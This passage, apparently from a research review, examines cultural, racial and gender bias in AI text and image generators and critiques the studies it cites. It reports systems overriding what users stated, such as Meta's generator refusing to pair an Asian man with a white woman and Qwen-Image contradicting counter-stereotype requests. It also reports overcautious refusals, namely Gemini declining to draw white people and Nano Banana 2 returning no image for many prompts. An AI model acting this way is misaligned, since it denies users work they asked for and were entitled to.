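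The three systems differed in which prompts they rejected. DALL·E 3 rejected 72 per cent of the political prompts about mainland China and 66 per cent of those about Taiwan, but fewer than 17 per cent of those about English-speaking countries. Imagen 4 rejected none of the prompts. A safety filter can therefore affect which countries appear in images, even if nobody designed it to.

### Telling a language model which culture to use

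The simplest method for text is cultural prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction such as "You are a citizen of Japan". It costs almost nothing and works with any model. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested it on eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

Eight models each answered a 24-question survey about values 50 times for each of six countries, and 50 times with no country specified. The answers give scores on six dimensions, such as individualism and attitudes to authority. The researchers added up the differences between each model's scores and those of real people in each country. When no country was specified, five of the eight models had scores closest to those of people in the United States.

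Naming the country reduced the total distance for seven models. DeepSeek-V3.1's total across the six countries fell by about a quarter, from 1,037 to 792 points. Llama 3.1 moved further from the requested country in five of six cases.

The results for France were particularly poor. Adding France to the prompt moved the models' answers further from French ones by this measure, and all eight models ended up closer to the United States than to France. Luther and Brown take this as a sign that the United States dominates how the models represent the West. The evidence for that is limited because one or two questions accounted for much of the variation on each dimension, so a model that misrepresents how French people feel about company rules could produce a similar result.

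A developer can have software search for a better instruction instead of writing one by hand. Eren, Michalak and colleagues did this for five open models in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026). The software proposed instructions, measured how far each model's answers to ten survey questions were from those of people in the target country, and searched for wording that reduced the distance. This worked better than a handwritten instruction in most cases, but not all.

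The method requires good survey data for the country. It also optimises the answers to ten questions on matters such as happiness and national pride, so a model could learn to answer them as Egyptians do and still put a pyramid in every story about Egypt.

### Steering a model's internal features

A prompt can only make use of what the model associates with its words. Steering changes the model's internal calculations directly. In Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, the procedure has four steps:

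1. Collect about 200 statements about each of 22 countries and run them through the model.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, to find features that help identify a country. One responded to olives and was common to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey.
3. Average the features for the target country and subtract the average for the others.
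4. Convert the difference into a list of numbers, v, and add it to the model's internal activity, h, as the model writes.

The last step is h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. A higher α pushes the text further towards the country.

The researchers first used the features to find the defaults of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They gave it creative writing prompts that named no country and checked which country's features each answer most resembled. The United States came first with 33.1 per cent of answers, and the United Kingdom had 26.9 per cent. An even split would give each country about 4.5 per cent. England and Scotland were listed separately, so the total British share may be higher.

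They then asked for each of the 22 countries by naming it in the prompt, steering the model, or doing both. Their concentration index is zero when the answers are spread evenly across countries and rises as more of them come from a few.

| Method | Concentration | Closest to the US | Closest to the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 33.1% | 26.9% |
| Country in the prompt | 0.115 | 19.8% | 15.5% |
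| Steering | 0.051 | not given | not given |
| Both | 0.045 | 13.1% | 10.7% |

An even spread is the right result here because the researchers requested every country. The table shows how well each method reached its targets, not whether steering gives a model an even default when the user doesn't specify a country. The comparison also favours steering, because the index relies on the same features that steering increases. A text can score as Thai because the researchers added the Thai features, even if a Thai reader wouldn't recognise it as Thai.

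Separate ratings partly answer this objection. Two AI judges compared steered texts with texts from prompts that named the country. For cultural faithfulness, they preferred the steered text in 48 per cent of comparisons and the prompted one in 24 per cent, with the rest tied. For less common cultural details, they preferred the steered text by 53 per cent to 17. When steering was combined with prompting, its share of wins rose to 55 per cent for faithfulness and 59 per cent for rarity.

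Steering's advantage over prompting is probably smaller than these figures suggest. For each country, Khanuja and colleagues chose the lowest strength at which steering scored higher than prompting, so its higher score is partly a result of that choice. Rare details can also be wrong or exotic, and nobody from the countries judged the texts.

Steering won 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand and lost 3, but it won 5 and lost 11 for Egypt, and won 5 and lost 10 for Israel. When the prompt also named the country, steering won more comparisons than it lost for both Egypt and Israel. The researchers suggest that the features alone didn't identify these two countries clearly enough.

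Steering is harder to use than a prompt. It requires access to the model's internals, a suitable set of features and a separate steering strength for each country. Steering too strongly makes the writing less fluent, and Khanuja and colleagues discarded settings that scored below five out of ten. They also warn that strong steering could produce caricatures, and that a feature may affect behaviour unrelated to culture.

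### Drawing more varied samples

A developer can also widen the range of outputs without choosing a target culture or group, usually by raising the temperature. At a temperature of T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. In the earlier surgeon example, where training raised the probabilities to the power of 3, a temperature of 3 would exactly reverse the effect.

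But temperature affects every word, so a setting high enough to correct the pronoun could ruin the story.

Asking for several answers at once, as Zhang and colleagues did, avoids some of this. It uses more computing, since the model may write five stories for a user who reads one. Similarly, the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 can make several pictures from one prompt.

Blocking common outputs takes fewer resources but is less reliable, as Mozo Quesada and colleagues found with their lists of forbidden names. Wider sampling also leaves the model's default unchanged. If a model gives "a person" dark skin in one of every 400 pictures, drawing four pictures instead of one raises the chance of seeing such a person from 0.25 per cent to about 1 per cent.

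## Whether systems follow the context a user gives

Developers aim most corrections at prompts that leave something open, but users often say who or where they mean. The harder a system pushes towards variety, or towards bland output with no particular setting, the more likely it is to override those details. If a user asks for a story about an Egyptian girl who loses a tooth, for example, the system may make her Brazilian. Relying more heavily on context increases the risk of caricature, in which one detail determines everything else, so the story may take place inside a pyramid because the girl is Egyptian.

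A user can state context by writing "a Korean grandmother" or uploading a photograph. Context can also be implied, so that the system has to work it out from the subject, the language of the prompt or something the user said earlier.

### An order of precedence

A system can limit both risks by ranking its sources of information and using each source only for attributes that higher-ranked sources leave open. For example, someone who has mentioned teaching at a school in Nairobi might ask for "a young Catholic priest teaching children to read".

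| Rank | Source | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stated attributes | The priest is young and is teaching children |
| 2 | Facts implied by the subject | The priest is a man |
| 3 | Clues about the user | The classroom and the people in it are probably Kenyan |
| 4 | Default | Everything else, such as the priest's build and how many of the children are girls |

If the user adds "in Warsaw", the classroom should be Polish, because the stated city outranks the clue. Developers can still neutralise defaults under this order, but only at the fourth rank, where they can vary the priest's build and the mix of girls and boys without contradicting the user. Each source should also determine only the details it is evidence for. Nairobi suggests a Kenyan classroom, but not a poor one.

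The order of the first two ranks is debatable. If someone asks for "a woman Catholic priest", the stated gender conflicts with the Church's rule that only men can be priests. OpenAI's stated policy is to follow such requests even when the result is historically inaccurate. That seems right in most cases, because this user, unlike one who writes only "a Catholic priest", has asked for a woman. If the picture might mislead someone, the system can draw it and add a note.

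The subject of a prompt also implies some facts more strongly than others. *Beyond Overcorrection* distinguishes attributes that are part of a word's meaning ("actress"), those that follow from an institution's rules ("pope") and those that are simply true so far, such as every US president having been a man. Facts of the last kind can change, so a prompt about a US president in 2060 leaves gender open.

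*Beyond Overcorrection* tests whether generated images reflect such facts, using 100 pictures of each of 60 subjects. Precision is the percentage of the groups shown that belong in the pictures, and recall is the percentage of the groups that belong in the pictures that are shown. If pictures of the pope include both men and women, precision for gender is 50 per cent. If pictures of farmers include only men, recall for gender is 50 per cent.

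Most generators had high precision and low recall. Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall but was more likely than the others to vary people when it shouldn't. The researchers also tried two ways to correct Stable Diffusion 3.5. Adding "male" or "female" at random produced more variety but also more errors. Using a language model to first identify which attributes the prompt left open produced more variety with fewer errors. The test is small, and some of its labels are puzzling. For instance, it lists "Olympic medal winner" among the subjects with an assigned race.

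### Measuring how often a system overrides the user

The override rate is the share of outputs that contradict an attribute the user stated:

override rate = contradicting outputs ÷ all outputs for prompts that state the attribute

If a user asks for a woman and the picture shows a man, the system has overridden the request. If the picture instead shows someone in a spacesuit whose gender is unclear, the system has failed to follow the request but has not overridden it.

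Testers can measure how often a system follows the user's context with matched prompts that describe the same scene and differ in one attribute. One such set in Dai and colleagues' *IMPLICIT-Bench* consists of "a person sprinting on a track field" and two versions that specify a Black person and a White person. The open version shows the model's default, and the other two show whether the model follows requests that match the default as reliably as requests that contradict it.

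The kind of request a system overrides is a clue to the cause. A strong learned default should mostly override requests that go against it, such as one for a female mechanic, while a heavy-handed correction should mostly override requests that agree with the default, as when Gemini refused to draw white people. To confirm the cause, a developer could run the same prompts with the correction switched on and off. The test needs a fair number of outputs, because a system that overrides 5 per cent of requests will show no errors in about a third of 20-picture samples.

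### Stated attributes in new pictures

The best-known case of a learned default apparently overriding users came in April 2024, two months after the Gemini episode. The journalist Mia Sato tried dozens of times to get Meta's image generator to draw an East Asian man with a white woman. According to VentureBeat, prompts such as "Asian man and white wife" repeatedly produced two Asian people. Only one picture matched its prompt. It showed an Asian woman with a white husband who looked noticeably older, although the prompt didn't mention age.

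CNN's *Meta’s AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples* describes the same failure in the broadcaster's own test. By 10 April the tool could draw such couples but still failed on some prompts, according to NextShark's *Meta’s AI finally imagines an Asian man and a white woman together*. These reports show that the problem was easy to reproduce, but not how often or why it occurred.

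Dai and colleagues measured whether Qwen-Image follows the context a user gives, using three pictures per prompt. An AI judge labelled the pictures, and the researchers grouped the scenes by how often the open prompt produced the stereotype.

| Open prompt showed the stereotype in | Requests for the stereotype followed | Requests for the opposite followed | Requests for the opposite overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
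| No pictures | about 38% | about 38% | 2.8% |
| All three pictures | 97% | 54% | 31.0% |

The model contradicted nearly a third of the requests that went against a strong default. It drew a man every time the researchers asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation". When there was no stereotyped default, most of the failed images showed neither attribute, probably because some attributes, such as nationality and sexual orientation, are hard to show in a picture.

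The pattern held with a second AI judge and in new pictures from the same model. In Stable Diffusion 3, the gap between the two kinds of request grew from zero to 58.6 percentage points as the default got stronger. However, Dai and colleagues chose scenes in which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype, so the model's override rate on everyday prompts is probably lower. They tested the commercial generators GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 only on the open prompts. Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21 per cent of these, mostly those involving race, religion or professions.

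Image generators follow requests much more reliably for simple portraits. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) tested HiDream, an open generator, with prompts for professional headshots that each named one of 16 combinations of gender, age and race. The pictures matched the request 97.4 per cent of the time. A plain headshot contains little that competes with the stated attributes, whereas removal work brings its own associations.

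### Edits that change the person in a photograph

An uploaded portrait shows what a person looks like in more detail than a prompt can, yet image editors sometimes change the person's apparent race. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave three open editors 84 portraits, 12 from each of seven racial groups, and 20 instructions. The instructions asked the editor to show the person as, for example, a cleaner, a chief executive or a wheelchair user, but never to change their race, gender or skin colour.

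Two AI models compared the 5,040 edited pictures with the originals. They judged that the three editors had lightened the person's skin in 62 to 71 per cent of the pictures. This happened in 72 to 75 per cent of edits of Black and Indian people, compared with 44 per cent of edits of white people. The person's race appeared to change in 14 per cent of edits of Indian people and 1 per cent of edits of white people.

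The lightening figures are probably too high. Human ratings of 500 of the pictures showed, on average, only about a third as much lightening as the AI models' ratings, although they also showed a difference between racial groups. Some of the lightening may be ordinary brightening of the whole picture, which would explain why white people's skin often became lighter too. The gap in apparent race change is harder to dismiss, although each racial group had only twelve portraits.

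Adding a description of the person's skin, face and hair to the instruction reduced changes in race. On a scale from 1 (no change in race) to 5, Seo and colleagues report that scores for FLUX.2-dev, the editor with the most drift, fell by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for white people. The size of the effect is doubtful because this editor's average score was only 1.62 and could not have fallen by more than 0.62, yet the reported reductions average 0.87 across the seven groups. If scores did fall, the fix works, but it is mainly people who aren't white who have to describe a face that is already in the image.

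### Clues that models notice but do not use

A model can fail to follow implied context by missing the clue or by noticing it and not using it. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) distinguished these failures using units of measurement, which have a correct answer in most countries. They wrote conversations for users from ten countries and ended each with a question about a picture, such as what the temperature is. In one conversation, the user mentions buying a thermometer from Fnac, a French retailer, so the answer should be in Celsius.

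Models named the user's country correctly about 80 per cent of the time when given one clue, and nearly always when given two. Their choice of units improved much more slowly as clues were added, even though they were instructed to suit the answer to the user. The gap narrowed for most models when the user stated their country, but Llama 3.2 still often got the units wrong.

Telling the models to infer the user's background before answering nearly closed the gap in the larger ones. Evidently, these models had both pieces of information but did not connect them. The study tested fairly small models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and models larger than those tested may do better without the instruction.

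The models' defaults for country and units were also inconsistent with each other. When asked for the user's country without any clues, the models mostly answered "unknown", and their most common guess was the United States. But they mostly gave measurements in metric units, which Americans seldom use.

Adapting units is relatively safe because a wrong guess does the user little harm. Guessing a user's identity to choose a story's heroine is riskier. Miao and colleagues also tested vaguer expressions, such as what counts as "evening" or "a few". These have no correct answer, but models adapted them more when given more clues.

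### The gap between implied and stated culture

The language of a prompt is a common clue to the user's culture. When researchers asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange", as an English speaker might, but it correctly answered "green" when they asked about pumpkins in Japan.

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, call this difference the explicit–implicit localisation gap. They measured it with multiple-choice questions about things like local names and cities, in which one option was American and the other came from the country in question:

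gap = accuracy when an English prompt says "I live in [country]" − accuracy when the question is only translated

The gap between prompts that named the country and prompts that only used its language was usually above 10 percentage points, and reached 68 for one small model in Bengali. It was 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and 22 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Adding a single local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or currency, greatly narrowed the gap. Tests that always name the country therefore measure a model's knowledge but overestimate how well it adapts for people who just type a question in their own language.

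Stating the culture has a drawback in open-ended writing. Veselovsky and colleagues gave five models 24 story prompts, 30 times each, with and without a sentence about where the user lives. They measured how similar the stories were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Model | Culture implied by language | Culture stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.333 | 0.359 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.337 | 0.368 |
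| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.298 | 0.323 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.301 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.324 |

The stories became only slightly more alike in every model, and GPT-4o's change is small enough to be chance. An AI judge also rated the stories with a stated culture as more stereotypical, but nobody from the countries concerned read them.

Steering a model's internal activity avoided most of the loss of variety caused by naming the country in the prompt. For Gemma 2 9B in Russian, similarity (where a higher score means less variety) was 0.265 with no stated culture, 0.312 with a stated culture and 0.283 with steering. But steering was less accurate on factual questions. On questions about cities, steered models chose the local answer at most 80 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent when the prompt named the country. A developer may want to state the culture in the prompt for factual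 questions and use steering for fiction.

### Stories for 193 nationalities

When a user states a nationality, a system can adapt a story by changing a few names and foods or by changing what happens. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) calls the first approach templated localisation and the second holistic localisation. In a templated story about honesty, Mark returns extra change at a coffee shop in Chicago and Biren does the same at a tea shop in Bangalore. In a holistic version, Biren drives an auto-rickshaw in Mumbai and turns round in heavy traffic to return a passenger's bag.

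To find out which approach models take, the researchers asked five of them for children's stories in English on 125 topics for children of 193 nationalities. The analysis had three steps:

1. They scored each word by how strongly it was associated with each nationality. Names such as Arjun and Haruto scored high.
2. They trained a classifier to identify the nationality from the story, then hid the highest-scoring words until it could do no better than guess.
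3. They measured how much wording the remaining texts shared.

The classifier nearly always identified the nationality correctly from GPT-4o mini's full stories. Its performance fell to chance once the researchers hid the top 11 per cent of the words associated with each nationality. The share they had to hide ranged from 9 to 17 per cent across the five models. Many of the remaining sentences were the same for different countries. Stories for 163 nationalities had a school called "[name] Academy" or "[name] Elementary", and stories for 58 had a child who loved to play a sport, such as baseball for Americans, cricket for Indians and hockey for Canadians.

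This is good evidence that a small set of words is enough to identify a story's nationality, but weaker evidence that the stories differ only in those words. The researchers trained the classifier on complete stories, where names alone identify the nationality, so it could succeed without learning differences in plot. A classifier trained on the stories with those words hidden might still detect such differences. Bhatt and colleagues found that stories for the same nationality remained slightly more alike than stories for different ones.

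The shared wording is also limited. Hiding the words raised the overlap in four-word sequences between GPT-4o mini's stories for different nationalities from 1.6 to 2.1 per cent. But stories for the same nationality overlapped by only 2.5 per cent, so by this measure two stories for different countries are 83 per cent as alike as two for the same country. Rettberg and Wigers reached a similar conclusion by reading plots, so the finding doesn't depend only on word counts. Both studies used small or older models.

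The researchers also compared the distinctive words with a list of known stereotypes. For 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, the stereotypes they found were offensive on average. But few of the distinctive words were on the list. Even for Australia, which had the highest share in GPT-4o mini's stories, the figure was under 2 per cent, so a country's average may depend on a handful of words.

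Stories for different cultures can reasonably share a plot. A publisher adapting one story for several countries wants to keep the plot, and a story about returning extra change can teach children anywhere about honesty. Sharing a plot becomes a problem when a system handles every request this way, because a user who asks for an Indian story then gets the default story with an Indian name in it.

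### When one stated detail changes the rest

A stated attribute can also affect unrelated details. Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested this with bedtime stories in *Biased Tales*. When the prompt described the main character as a girl instead of a boy, attributes related to appearance increased by 55 per cent. Stories about non-Western children emphasised heritage, tradition and family far more than stories about Western children. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) extends this work to eight languages and pairs each language with each cultural description, so that researchers can separate their effects.

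*Once Upon a Bias* (2026) proposes that when a prompt doesn't mention a child's interests, changing the child's gender should not systematically narrow the abilities, activities or roles in the story. This fits the order of precedence, because a parent who asks for "a bedtime story for my daughter" has specified the listener's gender but not whether she likes astronomy or animals. The standard doesn't require identical stories, and a parent can still ask for a story about a princess.

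Image generators can also draw an object differently depending on who the prompt says it is for. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) reports on 8,000 pictures of objects that five image generators drew for people of different ages, genders and races. In 852 cases, all the pictures for a group shared a feature, such as rose gold laptops for women and chocolate-brown teddy bears for Black people. When the prompt named no group, the objects looked most like those drawn for middle-aged people and for white people.

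An override rate would miss all of these effects, because a story about a girl's pretty hair doesn't contradict anything in the prompt. To detect them, a tester has to change one stated attribute and check whether unrelated details change too.

### Which nationalities get which roles

Stating one character's nationality can also affect how a model portrays the others. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500,000 short stories about Americans written by five older models. Half the prompts gave one character power over another, as in "an American doctor who provides critical care for a patient in need". In stories from these prompts, characters identified as non-American were in the weaker position 8,919 times and in the stronger one 145 times, a ratio of about 61 to 1.

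The ratio is much less striking than it looks. The prompts had already made the stronger character American, so a foreign character could usually appear only as the weaker one. The models did choose which nationality to give each weaker role.

| Countries | Most common role | Share of their characters |
|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | New employee mentored by an American software developer | 59% |
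| Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Peru, Syria | Patient of an American doctor | 58% |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | Patient of an American nurse | 51% |
| Argentina, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and nine others | Friend learning a skill from an American | 20% |

People from the last group of countries appeared in a wider range of stories, and about three quarters of those stories were about friends or partners. The prompts named only Americans, so the difference between being a friend and being a patient can't come from them. The second character's nationality, which the prompts left open, depended heavily on the role.

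The researchers then tested whether models simply favour whichever country the prompt names. Each prompt gave the stronger role to a character from one of 195 countries, as in "a star student from Iran", and GPT-4.1 Nano wrote 292,500 stories in total. Only 172 contained a character identified as coming from another country, always in the weaker role. Prompts about the United States produced 21 of these, the most of any country, followed by the Netherlands with six. This suggests that American settings make a foreigner in need of help more likely, though the counts are small.

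Nguyen and colleagues argue that the change of model explains little of the drop, because the rate for American prompts was similar in both studies, at 1.8 and 1.4 per cent. But the first rate includes stories from prompts with no difference in power. Without those stories, it is about 3.6 per cent, so the newer model may explain part of the drop.

When prompts named a country, its people had the stronger roles in the stories, but the stories also used stock scenery. Phrases such as "mango tree" and "bustling market" were typical of stories about poorer and formerly colonised countries, while "final exam" was typical of those about richer ones. One story gives an insurance agent in Kabul the stronger role, as the prompt requested, but caricatures the setting as a market where insurance is "a foreign concept to many".

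### When treating groups alike is the wrong answer

Following context sometimes requires a model to treat groups differently. Wang and colleagues call this ability difference awareness. They give the example of Gemini recommending the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. A system that ignores race in casting would not rule out this suggestion, even though the emperor's race is relevant to the role.

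The main score in their tests, DiffAware, is the share of the questions calling for a distinction that a model gets right. A second score, CtxtAware, penalises unwarranted distinctions:

CtxtAware = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions made where the groups should be treated alike)

Suppose a model correctly picks out a group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction and wrongly picks one out in 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its DiffAware score is 0.6 and its CtxtAware score is 600 ÷ 800, or 0.75. A model that treats everyone alike gets zero for DiffAware. Using both scores prevents a model from doing well by always distinguishing between groups.

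Among the ten models tested, the more capable ones had higher CtxtAware scores, but their DiffAware scores were no better. Wang and colleagues suspect that the DiffAware result depends on how developers adjust models after initial training. They tested only adjusted models, so they couldn't show that training for fairness had caused the problem. Their prompt experiment is more direct evidence, since telling models to avoid bias usually lowered the scores.

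The tests leave out open-ended tasks such as writing a story about a doctor, because it's unclear from the prompt whether the story should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be. Wang and colleagues recommend letting the user choose in these cases. For example, Google Translate offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" as translations of the same Turkish sentence, because Turkish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she".

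*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* tests a way to improve DiffAware scores. The model first decides whether the situation calls for treating the groups alike or differently, then answers the question. The paper tested ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6-Luna and Kimi K2.6, on four sets of questions. This method had the best DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set. It usually beat defining the two kinds of treatment for the model or asking it to review its answer.

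That study used only the questions about values, such as whether to make a special effort to recruit Black lecturers, so a higher score partly means closer agreement with the people who wrote the test. Replacing the model's first decision with the correct one also didn't always improve its final answer.

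## Whether balanced numbers remove the bias

A generator can match any target for how many people from each group appear and still portray the groups differently. Supporters and critics of correction often assume that bias is a matter of these numbers. They disagree about which reference distribution to use, but both treat a generator that matches the right one as unbiased.

Suppose an image generator draws ten doctors, five women and five men. Four of the men and one of the women are operating, and the others are comforting patients. The set matches equal shares exactly, but the roles are divided unevenly between women and men. An auditor can measure that difference by using total variation distance to compare the women's roles with the men's, instead of comparing an output with a reference. With only two roles, the distance is the gap between the 80 per cent of men and the 20 per cent of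 women who are operating, which is 60 percentage points. The same calculation works for clothes or settings.

*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) cites examples of both problems from search engines. A search for "doctor" returned more pictures of men than women, which is a problem of numbers. A search for "Black girls" returned pornographic websites, while a search for "white girls" did not, and more results of the same kind would not have fixed this.

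### Stories in which most workers are women

Several language models now over-represent women in stories about people at work. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to begin a story about someone in each of 106 jobs. Each model wrote 75 openings per job, or 7,950 per model. Software inferred the main character's gender from the name, and its labels matched the researchers' own in 98.8 per cent of 3,000 stories. Women typically made up between 65 and just over 80 per cent of the characters.

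Chen and colleagues then ranked the jobs from most male to most female for each model. They compared these rankings with the American workforce and with a survey asking people how male or female they think each job is. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The models scored 0.46 to 0.74 against the survey and 0.34 to 0.66 against the workforce. A score of 0.7 means that about 85 per cent of pairs of jobs are in the same order.

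Every model was closer to the stereotypes than to the workforce, but this may partly be because the workforce figures combine some jobs that the survey separates, such as writer and author. It is more certain that the models raised the share of women in nearly every job and largely kept the jobs in the same order when ranked by that share.

The shift can also be very uneven across occupations. *LLM Bias Evaluation* (2024) reports that Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro made 1 per cent of its software engineers men, compared with 80 per cent in the American workforce. The model still made nearly all butchers and firefighters men and nearly all nurses women.

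In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) investigated when this shift happens. They collected 9,600 narratives about people in 15 jobs from four successive versions of a small OLMo 3 model, using prompts that didn't state a gender. Another model labelled each person's gender. In a separate test where the prompt stated the gender, its labels were right 90.5 per cent of the time.

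Each stage of adjustment made female characters more common, though carpenters and mechanics remained overwhelmingly male. The odds of a female character (the number of women divided by the number of men) were 2.31 times the original model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise the share of women in a job from 50 to 76 per cent, but from 2 to only 6 per cent.

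The cause of the shift is unclear. Chen and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected. They point out that GPT-2 XL, which predates this kind of adjustment, made 82 per cent of its characters men. But GPT-2 XL differs from newer models in many other ways. In the example answers used to train OLMo, words for women were only 7.7 per cent more common than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 jobs referred to men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that this data can't explain the shift.

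### How models describe those women

In *More of the Same* (2025), Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether models' descriptions of people changed along with the numbers of women and men. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 for personas and biographies of people in 63 jobs, without stating a gender. Software then assigned each person a gender by counting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". Women were the majority on average, even in many jobs that men dominate in the United States, though not in manual jobs such as plumber and carpenter.

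To compare descriptions, the researchers first removed the difference in numbers. They kept generating texts until they had at least 100 about women and 100 about men for each job and prompt, leaving out jobs where either gender was too rare. They then found the words that were significantly more common for each gender. Finally, they did the same for texts in which the prompt had asked for a woman or a man, and calculated a score:

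score(S) = d(S, W) − d(S, M)

S is the set of distinctive words for one gender when the prompt left gender open. W and M are the sets of distinctive words when the prompt asked for a woman or a man, respectively. The function d averages the distance in meaning from each word in the first set to the closest word in the second. A negative score means that the words in S resemble those for requested women.

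The scores for women and men differed significantly in all three models. When a model wrote about a woman without being asked to, it described her much as it would have if the user had asked for one. Words about caring, empathy and appearance were typical of women in more jobs than they were typical of men. Words about family were more typical of men, the reverse of the stereotype.

Some of the other differences are harder to call harmful. Words about academic achievement and resilience were also more typical of women. Mickel and colleagues object that such language presents success as a matter of individual effort and ignores the obstacles women face, but many readers would take the mention of a doctorate in a biography as a compliment. The tests show that the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure whether a reader would notice them.

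Mickel and colleagues argue that adding women can spread stereotypes. Suppose a model writes 100 biographies of people in one job, and 40 per cent of those about women dwell on how caring they are. If the number of women rises from 20 to 70, the number of stereotyped biographies rises from 8 to 28. But the number of women described without the stereotype also rises, from 12 to 42, and readers see many more women in the job. Balancing can therefore do some good even if the descriptions don't change. Mickel and colleagues say that their results are not a reason for developers to stop correcting bias.

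Gadhia and colleagues found smaller differences with other measures. They compared how varied and how positive the stories were. When the model chose the gender, adjustment affected stories about women and men similarly. But when the prompt stated the gender, training made the content of stories about men much more varied and had little or no lasting effect on the variety of stories about women. None of these measures detects stereotyped words, so the results are compatible with those of Mickel and colleagues.

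### Talking animals without a gender

The studies of workers concern balancing, or something that looks like it, whereas Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, studied stories in which models often leave gender out. The University of Washington researchers gave six models the start of a story in which a talking animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a kitchen. They varied the animal, the place and the temperature, and collected 23,800 completions of up to three sentences.

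The researchers used software to identify which pronouns referred to the animal. They checked it against 200 stories they had labelled by hand and found it highly accurate. They also reviewed the stories it had labelled as neutral. For comparison, they used 1,327 completions that readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, had written for nearly the same story.

| Writer | No gender | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
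|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| Human readers | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

"No gender" covers animals called "it" and those referred to only by a noun, such as "the pig". Of the 23,800 stories, 9,673 had a male animal and only 513 had a female one. GPT-4o is also one of the models that Chen and colleagues found writing mostly about women at work, but that tendency did not extend to its animal characters.

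Finkley and colleagues argue that relying on neutral language can make gender bias worse. The table only partly supports this. OLMo used neutral language most, yet its ratio of female to male animals was close to the human one. GPT-5.1 used it least and had one of the most lopsided ratios, so neutral language can't be the whole cause of the bias.

The stories set at a river, the only setting the human readers had, give better evidence. In these, the models made 31.6 per cent of the animals male and 2.8 per cent female. The models' stories had about a fifth fewer male animals than the human stories and about four fifths fewer female ones, so neutral language seems to have replaced mainly females. Walsh told ScienceAlert that the team's hypothesis was that developers had trained the models to do this, but that outsiders can't check because most of the models are proprietary.

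Removing gender markers makes the skew appear less often, but doesn't correct it unless the developer removes nearly all of them. In 200 stories like these, about 114 animals would have no gender, 82 would be male and 4 female. If the developer removed the gender from half of the 86 gendered animals, 41 males and 2 females would be left, the same ratio as before. If the developer balanced the 86 instead, there would be 43 of each.

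For a single story, leaving out the gender is a reasonable choice. "It" is ordinary English for a bird, the user didn't ask for a male or female one, and a child can imagine either. Finkley and colleagues support gender-neutral language in general, but they note that these models used "they" for a single animal only twice and that "it" can make a talking character seem like an object. The stronger objection is that if a child hears many such stories, nearly every animal with a gender will be male, and the neutral ones won't make up for that if the child assumes they are male too. The study did not test how children or adults picture an animal called "it".

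The fault therefore lies more in the 43 per cent of stories that assign a gender than in the 57 per cent that don't. Finkley and colleagues propose a more equal mix of genders that still includes some ambiguous characters, which would keep the neutral stories and change the rest.

### Totals that hide a skew

A total can look balanced because opposite skews cancel out, as in Weinmann and colleagues' study of image generators. They tested DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL in early March 2025 and again four weeks later. One researcher labelled the gender of each person, and a second researcher agreed with the label on every image in a 20 per cent sample.

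| Generator | Women for "person" | Women for "warm person" | Women for "competent person" | Women overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 48% | 45% | 28% | 41% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 88% | 81% | 0% | 56% |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84% | 88% | 42% | 71% |

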